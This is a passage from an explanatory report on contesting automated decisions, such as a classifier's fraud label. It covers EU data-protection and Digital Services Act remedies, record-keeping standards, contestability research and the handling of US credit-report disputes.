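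On one interpretation of Article 16, the person seeking a correction bears the burden of proof. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (2024) describes a standard of "objective verifiability", under which people must provide objectively verifiable evidence that the data they want instead are accurate. A utility bill can prove an address, but nobody can verify a prediction about an event that has not happened yet, or prove that software has misjudged their emotions. Many people also never find out about such inferences, because companies treat them as trade secrets. Still, there is a good reason to require proof, because people who did commit fraud would also dispute a fraud label, and a record that dropped every disputed entry would be useless.

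Ana is in a stronger position than someone disputing a credit score, because any fraud on her account would already have happened. She can produce the coach firm's invoice, and thirty parents can confirm that they paid for a school trip. This is objective evidence against "Ana is a probable fraudster". It does not help her replace the 72%, because she would have to prove the correct figure and has no way to calculate it.

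The CJEU instead judges accuracy by the purpose for which the controller collected the data. An exam measures what a candidate knew on the day, so the mistakes in Nowak's script were an accurate record of his knowledge, and he could not use data protection law to correct them. The court added that a script could be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with another candidate's, lost part of it or misrecorded the examiner's opinion. The payment company can argue that its classifier is in the examiner's position. The label would then be accurate as long as it belongs to the right account and matches the classifier's output. Ana could correct a label that belonged to a namesake, but her complaint is that the classifier was wrong, and she could not correct that.

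In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude from the case law that the court gives people control over the data used in an evaluation but very little over the evaluation itself. To challenge the evaluation, people have to use the law of the field in which it was made.

But a fraud ledger has a different purpose from an exam script. Lenders consult it to avoid fraudsters, and for that purpose a fraud label on an honest customer is wrong, even if the company copied it correctly from the classifier. A later case supports this argument. An Iranian refugee, VP, obtained asylum in Hungary in 2014 with medical certificates stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority still registered VP as female, and in 2022 it refused to change the entry without proof of surgery.

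*GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), a CJEU press release, explains the ruling in this case, known as *Deldits*. If the entry's purpose was to identify VP, it would appear to refer to the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth. An entry can therefore match a birth certificate and still be inaccurate for the register's purpose. The authority could ask, within reason, for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery. A medical certificate, including a psychiatric diagnosis, could be enough. This is a lower bar than objective verifiability, because a diagnosis is a professional's judgement.

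National courts have to apply the test and may reach different results. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, reports that Hungary's highest court has since rejected the view that accuracy requires a record to reflect a person's gender identity. The blog argues that this decision violates EU law.

The controller can also influence the result, because it states the purpose. Ana's label is accurate almost by definition if the ledger exists "to record our classifier's outputs", but wrong if it exists "to warn members about fraudulent accounts". The GDPR limits this influence by requiring controllers to specify their purposes when they collect the data, so a company that justified its ledger as a fraud warning can't easily redescribe it as an archive once Ana complains. A person and a company may also disagree about which facts matter for a profile, a problem Silva Gomes discusses, and the law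 does not make clear whose view prevails.

The careful wording the ICO recommends can also weaken Ana's claim. "The classifier estimated a 72% risk on 3 March" remains true after she proves her innocence, so she has less to correct.

Ana's better argument against the 72% is that the data are incomplete. Silva Gomes gives the example of someone who faces proceedings over a debt that turns out to be another person's. The proceedings did take place, but a decision based only on them would rest on misleading information. Silva Gomes would treat such data as incomplete and let the person complete them. Ana's score similarly leaves out the invoice and the parents.

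The missing evidence could change the figure a lot. Suppose 80% of the innocent people with a 72% score could produce documents as good as Ana's, and 2% of the fraudsters could. Of 1,000 people with the score, 224 innocent ones and about 14 fraudsters would have such documents, so the risk for someone who has them is about 6%. Both figures are correct. The 72% is the risk for a person about whom the company knows only the payments, and the 6% also takes the documents into account.

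However, Article 16 does not expressly require the company to recalculate the score. If the company only stores Ana's statement next to an unchanged 72%, the lenders' software will probably keep reading the number. Silva Gomes similarly objects that supplementary statements leave the two views side by side and give the person no control over the data.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new legal right covering inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but lead to important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

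Ana's label would fall under this right because it damages her reputation. The payment company would have to show how often accounts with the label turn out to be fraudulent. In the invented screening system, 69% of the labelled people did not belong to the category, so its operator could not justify calling them "probable" fraudsters. Michigan's unemployment agency could not have justified its automated findings of fraud either, because most were false. But a score of 72% would pass if 72% of the accounts with that score were fraudulent, even though Ana is among the other 28%. The advance check would stop bad classifiers, but it would do little to help an innocent person with an unusual pattern of payments, who would still need someone to look at her documents.

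Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that they would have to reconcile the right with trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The CJEU has since weakened the trade secrets objection by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to show its secrets to a regulator or a court. In 2017 they and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the CJEU recognised one in 2025. A clear explanation of how a company reached a conclusion still does not show that the conclusion is reasonable.

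Neither the exam case nor the asylum case decided how the law treats a correct calculation about an innocent person. The purpose test gives Ana a good case against "probable fraudster", because she has evidence about a past event and the ledger exists to warn lenders about fraud. For the "72%" score, she would do better to have the data completed and to contest, under Article 22, any automated decision that relies on it, because neither step requires her to prove that the number is wrong.

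### The proposed amendments and the British rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have affected Ana. Its version of Article 22 would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. Controllers would also have had more grounds for refusing an access request or charging for it, for example if the person wanted the data for any purpose besides data protection. This could have hurt Ana if she needed the data to sue the payment company.

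SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection regulators warned that using access rights for other purposes should not automatically count as abuse, and asked for clarification of the changes on automated decisions. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. A ledger member that saw only an account number might then argue that the label was not personal data in its hands, and that Ana had no right to have its copy corrected.

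The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed both the change to Article 22 and the new definition from its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when the Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The existing articles continue to apply until the institutions agree on a text.

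Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A company no longer needs one of three exceptions to make significant decisions by software alone, and can rely on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved. If Ana lived in Britain, she could still dispute the label's accuracy, because the Act did not change the right to rectification, but she would find it harder to argue that the payment company should never have left the decision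 to software. The CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after Brexit and do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account.

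## What does a person need to challenge a verdict?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, Ana can contest a loan refusal that software decided alone, but first she has to know what to dispute. Her entry in the ledger contains a label, an account number, a date and a signature. If the payment company recorded nothing else in March, even a sympathetic employee could not tell in December whether the classifier had made a mistake.

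### Ten questions for a record

*Record Sufficiency*, by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, starts from four things a later reader may want to do with a record: explain the verdict, judge how far to rely on it, work it out again, or challenge it. Brandes uses a removal test to arrive at ten questions that a record must answer. If any one is left unanswered, the reader can no longer do at least one of those four things. The table lists the questions with invented answers for Ana's label.

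| Question | An answer that would help Ana |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | The payment company asserts that the account passes on stolen money |
| 2. Why was the answer not obvious? | Thirty equal payments in and one large payment out fit a fraud, but also a group purchase |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | The 31 payments, with their amounts and times |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Version 4 of the classifier, with no employee involved |
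| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The company labels every account that scores above 70%, and this one scored 72% |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | "Probable fraud", for payment companies only, until 3 September |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | That the account holder committed a crime, or would be a bad employee |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Nobody has shown a lawful reason for the payments |
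| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored payments and version 4 of the classifier |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Proof of a lawful reason, sent to the company's review team |

Ana's actual entry answers only parts of questions 1, 4 and 6. An answer to question 7 would have given the staffing agency less excuse for reading the label as proof of a crime. Question 8 matters most to Ana, because its answer makes her coach invoice evidence that the label has lapsed, rather than just support for a request for leniency. The answer to question 9 may be no. If an employee used personal judgement, the record can state that nobody can repeat that part, so the reader knows not to look for a formula.

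The company should also write the record when it makes the decision. A reader can't distinguish an honest account written months later from an excuse the company made up after Ana complained. American courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which must defend a decision on the grounds they gave when they made it.

Brandes designed a record format before writing the ten questions, and no experiment has yet tested whether people who receive such records challenge decisions more successfully. The argument for the list is the removal test, which holds up well in Ana's case. For most of the ten questions, one can name something she could not do if that question were removed.

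### A complete record can be false

A record can contain answers to all ten questions and still be untrue, so *Record Sufficiency* separates four properties. The first is whether the fields are present and consistent, which software can check. The second is whether the answers are specific enough to use, which a human reader has to judge. The third is whether the answers are true, which the reader has to check against something outside the record. The fourth is whether the decision was good, since a specific, truthful record may describe a bad one.

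Two invented records illustrate the last two properties. In one, two annotators voted for a label on a piece of data, one voted against it, and a model sided with the minority. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone appeared to agree. The false version passed all four of the paper's automatic checks. Only the annotation platform's log, which the person who settled the dispute did not write, would reveal the change.

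The other record was truthful. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial's registered outcome under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began, but the dates in the record showed that the change came earlier. This record also passed every check, but anyone could find the mistake by applying the rule to the dates, which is why Ana needs a record like it.

Brandes tested how much automatic checks can do by running them on 164 damaged versions of three invented records. Each version had a single defect.

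| Damage | Versions | Caught by the ordinary format check |
|---|---|---|
| A required part deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field that the particular subject requires deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts made to contradict each other, such as a rule that cites unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

Three stricter checks caught the remaining 113 versions, as expected, since the same person designed the damage and the checks. A more informative result is that the format's own published examples passed every check, although their instructions for making a challenge were identical in all five subject areas. A dispute about a data label and a dispute about a piece of software therefore had the same vague route. Ana would gain little from a ledger in which every entry ended with "contact the responsible department".

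### What platforms write down

The largest collection of real records of this kind comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule, why the content breaks the rule, whether software was involved, and how to seek redress. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

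Brandes compared the ten questions with the database's 35 fields. The fields can hold full answers to questions 3 to 6 (the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting status) and partial answers to questions 1 and 7. No field covers the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the status depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

The test then covered 25 real statements, each from a different platform, ranging from Reddit and Airbnb to national marketplaces. Nearly all dated from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but there was no independent human grader. In 18 of the 25, no text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this. When the explanation also had to include a fact about the particular item, 24 fell short. The one exception concerned a browser extension that asked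 for two permissions it did not use, a reason its developer could check and dispute.

None of the 25 records included a way to challenge the decision or indicated whether someone could repeat it. Only one expressed any doubt, by calling the user "suspected" of posting prohibited content. Another platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the required field for the facts. A third explained that its staff did not know when the user had created the content, so they had entered the date of the decision to make the upload work.

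The missing information about how to challenge a verdict is less serious than it looks, because Article 17 requires platforms to include it in the statement they send to the user, and Brandes did not examine those statements. But the omission matters to anyone who relies on the shared copy. If the payment company sends Ana a full letter but writes only the label to the ledger, a lender has no way of knowing that the label can be disputed.

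### Why an explanation is not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a good explanation of a classifier won't give a person grounds to overturn its verdict. They distinguish people who accept a refusal as correct and may want to know how to get a different answer next time, for example by paying off a debt, from people who think the verdict is wrong and need evidence against that particular verdict. Explanation methods mostly serve the first group.

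A common kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result. Ana might learn that the classifier would have cleared her if 29 parents had paid instead of 30. Two accounts that differ by one payment should get the same verdict, so one of these verdicts is wrong. But the classifier's mistake could be clearing the account with 29 payments, rather than flagging Ana's. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods, one that estimates how strongly each input raises or lowers the score and one that finds a few facts sufficient to determine the result. Most models make some errors on cases similar to any given person's, so a company could concede an error near Ana's case and keep the label.

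They then set out a condition that does apply to an individual verdict. It assumes that the model would give the right answer given accurate data. If a person proves that some of their data were false, and the model gives a different verdict on the true data, the original verdict was wrong by the company's own standard. The company could dispute this only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would undermine all its other verdicts too. To show this, the person needs a copy of the data and some way to rerun the model with different values.

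In the variation where a clerk's typing error linked Ana's account to stolen money, the classifier gives her 91% with the false report and 12% without it. The company labels accounts above 70%, so correcting the input changes the verdict, and the company has to withdraw it. If there were two false reports, each enough for the label on its own, Ana would have to find both, because removing only one would leave the verdict unchanged.

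The condition is not met in her actual case, because all thirty payments happened. The classifier will return 72% every time she runs it.

| Error | Does the verdict change when the model runs on true data? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier used a namesake's payments | Yes, unless the right person's payments also look suspicious | Proof of identity |
| A false report of stolen money | Yes, if the report made the difference | A correction from the other bank |
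| The classifier cleared Ana, but the software attached another customer's label | No, it had already given the right answer | The classifier's own log |
| Ana's school trip | No, every input is correct | Evidence the classifier never saw |
| Ben's account, which he has since recovered | Only with today's data, because the verdict was right in March | A newer verdict |

Freiesleben and colleagues propose two other kinds of evidence for cases like Ana's. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training a classifier involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. If a company repeated the training with different choices, it would get models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose it trains 20 models, and 13 label Ana while 7 clear her. If her payments justify the label, 7 models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 13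 are. A model chosen at random from the 20 therefore had at least a 35% chance of being wrong about Ana, and the company in effect chose one at random.

This only concerns whether the payments justify a score above 70%, so it can't help Ana if they do. If all twenty models correctly agree that most accounts with this pattern belong to fraudsters, she needs *overruling evidence*, a fact outside the model's inputs that would change the verdict if someone considered it. The coach invoice is such a fact. On the invented figures used earlier, documents like hers reduce the risk from 72% to about 6%, far below the company's threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the predictions make the best possible use of the data, considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

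In practice the company has no model trained on coach invoices, so a person has to read the invoice and decide how much weight to give it. The argument also assumes that both sides want the correct answer. A fraudster wants the label removed as much as Ana does and may forge an invoice. The paper doesn't settle who should provide and weigh the evidence when interests conflict. According to the paper, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to submit such evidence, see their data and test alternative inputs. Companies would object to the cost and to exposing their models. The reply is that a company unable to support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

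### The explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. That person can ask what role the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee made.

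*Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22* (Sønderborg and Bredkjær, 2026) explains that Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Where the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation, Article 86 adds only what the GDPR leaves out.

Ana could use it against a lender whose employee refused her loan after reading an AI system's credit assessment. It would probably not help her much against the payment company, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness but leaves out detecting financial fraud. Even the lender can truthfully explain that its system gave heavy weight to a fraud label while knowing nothing about how the label came about. Ana would learn which entry led to the refusal, but she would still have to prove that the entry is wrong.

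### Review by the issuer

The payment company is the obvious place to start a challenge because it has the payments and the classifier and can write a cancelling entry. However, it is judging its own work, and it admits a mistake each time it withdraws a label.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to run a free internal complaints system and forbids them to decide complaints by software alone. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions directly with the platforms in two years. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

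Whether a human reviewer adds anything depends partly on what the reviewer sees. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A reviewer of such an appeal sees the same material the classifier did, so someone in Ana's position would lose unless the reviewer happened to guess the innocent explanation.

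On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments by Meta, which owns both platforms, legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files, The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports. Unjustified account suspensions remain a problem, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

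Reviewers may also defer to the machine. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, point out that when someone approves a system's output with one click, the record shows that a person agreed but not what that person checked. They cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which concluded that both experts and novices over-trust automated advice, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design forced them to think before accepting it, although they liked those designs less.

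This research concerns automated advice in general, not appeals against verdicts, so it gives a reason to suspect that complaint reviewers defer to automated verdicts but does not measure whether they do. At Michigan's unemployment agency, 44% of the fraud findings in which an employee had played some part were still wrong. American credit bureaus have faced complaints that their investigations are perfunctory.

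### Review by an outside body

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Eleven of these bodies now exist. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*).

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, covers six social media platforms and has published unusually full figures. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. In the 2,907 cases where it could make that judgment, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the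 content, and the centre decided for the user by default.

A default decision in the user's favour often gains them nothing, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms, which have to engage in good faith but may refuse to comply. Suspended users do especially badly. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and obtained the content in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes told it that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, so nobody could show those users the basis for the verdict. Question 3 in the table above is meant to address this problem.

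When the centre does receive the content, the process can correct the record as well as the outcome. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and delete the "strike" against the account. TikTok later reported that it had done so. But the process would not help someone like Ben, because the centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts.

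Compliance varies widely between platforms. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues compare the reports of five dispute settlement bodies. At one of them, User Rights in Berlin, TikTok handled the content in line with the outcome of the case almost 90% of the time, and Meta's platforms about 13%. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights and others for Tremau, a company that sells content-moderation software and advice. Both organizations have an interest in the system's growth, but that interest is unlikely to explain the difference between platforms.

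| Who reviewed | Which cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves | 165 million decisions over two years | 30% |
| All outside bodies | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 cases in which it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | All 10,285 decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| User Rights | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72% |
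| User Rights | All concluded proceedings | 84% |

The figure for all outside bodies comes from the European Commission. The 84% and 88% totals partly measure how often platforms failed to send material. Outside bodies may also have a financial reason to attract cases. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward quantity instead of quality, and they call for research on the effect. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers under contract and published in November 2026, lists fees among five problem areas, along with exchanging case information and implementing decisions.

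No such body covers Ana's ledger. A data protection regulator could order the payment company to correct her data, which is more than a DSA dispute body can do, but it would need the same material to decide the case. An outside reviewer is not swayed by the issuer's pride in its verdict, but still depends on the issuer's records.

### Review by a second AI system

A second AI system could read every challenge within minutes, and it has no job to lose by overturning a verdict. But if it has only the information the classifier had, it will probably make similar mistakes. Twenty models trained on the same payments would all lack the information about the school trip. Disagreement among them is useful mainly for finding doubtful cases that a person should review.

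Akhtar and Freeman describe a more ambitious arrangement for classifying data from heating and cooling equipment. Several AI agents examine different evidence and submit arguments for or against a classification, each with a source and a score. A human can reject, change or add arguments, and after each step the software recalculates which classification is ahead. The system keeps the rejected arguments and commits nothing until the human has finished. An auditor can later recompute the result from the stored arguments without running any AI model, which answers question 9.

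In the researchers' invented warranty example, the arguments first favoured a faulty sensor, then a faulty linkage after a human intervened. In Ana's case, one agent might argue from the payment pattern and another from the invoice, and an employee could strike out a bad argument without understanding the classifier. But the evidence consists of examples about equipment, with scores the researchers chose as illustrations. They have not tested whether the arrangement produces better decisions or makes reviewers less deferential. In their software, the agent that writes an argument also sets its initial score, so that score is not an independent assessment.

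### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

People choose which verdicts to appeal, so if outside reviewers disagree with a platform in 59% of cases, the share of all its verdicts that are wrong may be higher or lower. Two invented systems show how far apart the two figures can be, even if every reviewer always gets the answer right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
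| Wrong verdicts | 1,000 (1%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Wrong verdicts that people appeal | 500 | 4,000 |
| Correct verdicts that people appeal | 500 | 4,000 |
| Success rate of appeals | 50% | 50% |

In general, the success rate is

The share of appealed verdicts that are wrong equals (error rate × share of wrong verdicts appealed) ÷ (error rate × share of wrong verdicts appealed + (1 − error rate) × share of correct verdicts appealed).

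Two systems could differ in how many wronged people appeal: half in system A, perhaps because the notice is clear and the form is short, but only a tenth in system B. Neither outsiders nor the company would know these shares, because the company can't tell which of the verdicts that nobody appealed were wrong. A platform could raise the share of its appeals that succeed by improving its classifier, if the remaining mistakes were so blatant that everyone affected complained.

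Deferential reviewers distort the figure in the other direction. If the reviewers in system A confirm half of the wrong verdicts without reading them, the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the classifier looks better. So the gap between the platforms' 30% and the outside bodies' 52% could come from deferential staff, from stronger cases reaching the outside bodies, or from default decisions. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

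Successful appeals give a minimum number of errors. If the reviewers are right, system A made at least 500 mistakes and system B at least 4,000. To estimate the actual error rate, the company has to check verdicts that nobody appealed. It could draw 400 at random and have reviewers decide each case before they see the system's verdict. If 60 turned out to be wrong, the error rate would be about 15%, give or take three or four percentage points. Michigan's review of its fraud findings also covered people who had never complained.

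## What has credit reporting shown about correcting records?

American credit bureaus have had a legal duty to investigate disputed entries since 1971, and they now process millions of disputes. No other duty to correct records has been tested for so long on that scale. A *credit bureau* is a company that collects data on how people repay their debts and sells reports about them. Three of them, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, cover the whole country, and people cannot opt out. Banks, card companies and debt collectors, which the law calls *furnishers*, supply the data. The lenders, landlords and employers who buy the reports are relying parties.

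Most entries in a credit file state facts, such as an unpaid debt of $2,400, rather than a classifier's verdicts. Credit files otherwise resemble Ana's ledger, because one company writes an entry, many others act on it, and the person it describes controls none of those companies. The bureaus also calculate credit scores from the entries, and those scores are automated verdicts.

### How a dispute works

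Suppose a bank reports a $2,400 card debt on Carla's credit file when the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Carla finds out when a lender refuses her a car loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended several times, requires a company that turns someone down because of a credit report to tell them so and name the bureau. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy. The Dutch tax authority gave no such notice to the people on its fraud list.

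Carla can dispute the entry with the bureau for free. The Act's section on disputes, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code, sets the deadlines. The day a dispute arrives counts toward the bureau's time to forward and investigate it.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date for Carla |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau receives her dispute | | Monday 2 March |
| The bureau sends it to the bank, with all the relevant information she supplied | 5 business days | 6 March |
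| The bureau finishes its investigation | 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information in the meantime | 31 March, or 15 April |
| The bureau sends her the result in writing | 5 business days after it finishes | 7 April, or 22 April |

The bureau can reject a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because Carla hasn't said what is wrong, but it has to tell her why. The bank has to investigate too. If it finds a mistake, it must tell every other nationwide bureau it sent the data to.

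The bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it. Carla can then have the bureau notify anyone who received her report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. She has to name these recipients, but her copy of the file lists them.

If the bank still says the debt is valid, the entry stays. Carla can add a statement, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it, and later reports must include the statement or a summary. Scoring formulas ignore these statements, the same weakness that Silva Gomes found in the European right to complete one's data.

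Under the U.S. Code (2017), a credit bureau can reinsert deleted data only if the furnisher certifies that the data are complete and accurate, and the bureau must then notify the consumer in writing within five business days.

Even if nobody disputes an entry, credit bureaus must leave most negative information out of their reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. These limits don't apply to criminal convictions, or to reports for very large loans or well-paid jobs. The rule doesn't stop bureaus from storing the older information.

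### Who has to prove what

The rule on unverifiable data favours Carla because she doesn't have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else. If the bank has lost its paperwork or doesn't answer in time, the bureau must delete the entry, even if the debt was hers. *Title 15, United States Code Section 1681i* (2014), a compilation of the section's legislative history, shows that the Act's original wording, which Congress replaced in 1996, already required bureaus to delete disputed information they could no longer verify. Under the European standard of objective verifiability, by contrast, the person has to supply the proof.

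Under the American rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to delete any disputed entry that it could no longer trace to a reason, and its list had about 100,000 such entries.

But the Act doesn't define "verify", and a bureau's usual method is to ask the furnisher. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her file, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt with the bureaus twice and then complained to a federal regulator. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2026 that all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, but did not address her documents. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three companies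 in January 2026.

### How often are the files wrong?

The best evidence comes from an old study of 1,001 people, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, reported to Congress in December 2012. The participants' credit scores and other characteristics resembled those of the population. With a trained helper, each participant reviewed their reports from the three credit bureaus (2,968 reports in all) and disputed anything that looked wrong and could affect their credit. The researchers then had the reports rescored.

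| Finding | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| At least one bureau changed a report after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Score rose enough to put them in a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

The FTC chose the participants instead of waiting for complaints, so these figures avoid the problem that makes successful appeals a poor guide to error rates. However, the study counted an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report, and bureaus must delete even accurate data if nobody can verify it, which could make the error rate look higher. Bureaus that wrongly rejected disputes made it look lower. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC interviewed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Of these, 84 still believed that their reports were wrong, and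 half of the 84 planned to give up.

About four in five of the people who found a possible error got something changed, which suggests that the procedure can work. But they had a helper, and the bureaus have since dropped most court judgments and tax debts from their files, so the error and success rates may not hold today.

### The case against Experian

On 7 January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sued Experian over its handling of disputes. In a press release, it accused the company of "sham investigations". The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the accusations, which Experian denies.

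Experian typically processes more than a million disputes a month. Its staff settle a minority of them from the documents consumers send. The rest go to the furnisher, the company that supplied the data, on a one-page electronic form. The form gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code, sometimes with a short description and attachments. The furnisher answers with a two-digit code meaning that the data are right or that Experian should change or delete them, and the two companies usually exchange nothing else.

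According to the CFPB, much of the information in a dispute is lost before it reaches the furnisher. Experian tells people who settled a debt by paying part of it to choose "Account paid in full" on its website, which has no option for settlements. It then sends the furnisher a general code for a disputed account status, although a code for settlements exists and Experian's staff use it for disputes that arrive by phone or post. Staff also sometimes fail to attach the consumer's documents, including letters in which a debt collector acknowledges full payment. As a result, a furnisher may investigate honestly but look into the wrong issue.

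The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepts impossible answers from furnishers. Some furnishers reported an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the consumer had paid everything off. In some such cases, Experian's rules altered the data until they looked consistent, without anyone asking the furnisher what had happened. Experian also did not consult bankruptcy court records that would have settled other disputes cheaply. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, call this deference to furnishers "parroting" and compare it to a judge who always rules for the defendants.

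Consumers could not always tell how their disputes had ended. Some letters said that Experian had "either updated or deleted" an entry. Others reported an update but showed identical before and after pictures of the account.

Some disputed debts also reappeared after being deleted, because the furnisher sold the account and the buyer reported the debt again under its own name. Experian's checks stopped only the original furnisher from reporting a deleted debt again. The CFPB argues that Experian could have caught many of these cases by comparing the original creditor, the balance and the date of the first missed payment.

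Three further allegations concern system failures. Between January 2018 and October 2021 Experian sent more than 2 million disputes to furnishers late. Between February 2019 and February 2020 it deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts without investigating, and later put some of the information back. In 2020 furnishers tried to correct accounts that wrongly listed someone as a joint user, but Experian's software rejected some of the corrections. Its staff then reviewed the cases by hand and still left the error in more than 1,700 files, even though the consumer and the furnisher agreed that the record was wrong.

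The parties spent most of 2025 arguing about whether the CFPB had sued in time. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* Experian's first motion to dismiss lists eleven counts under the FCRA. The CFPB had signed agreements to pause the time limit, but they were with a related company, Experian Holdings, and the court twice required the CFPB to amend its complaint. On 22 October 2025 the court rejected Experian's third motion. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides were exchanging evidence after a further ruling in January 2026. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

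Staffing gives some reason to believe them. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker. If each worked 2,000 hours that year and together they looked at every item, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. Software and furnishers deal with many items, so workers may have spent longer on some disputes, but only by not looking at others. TransUnion says it has since hired more people but doesn't say how many.

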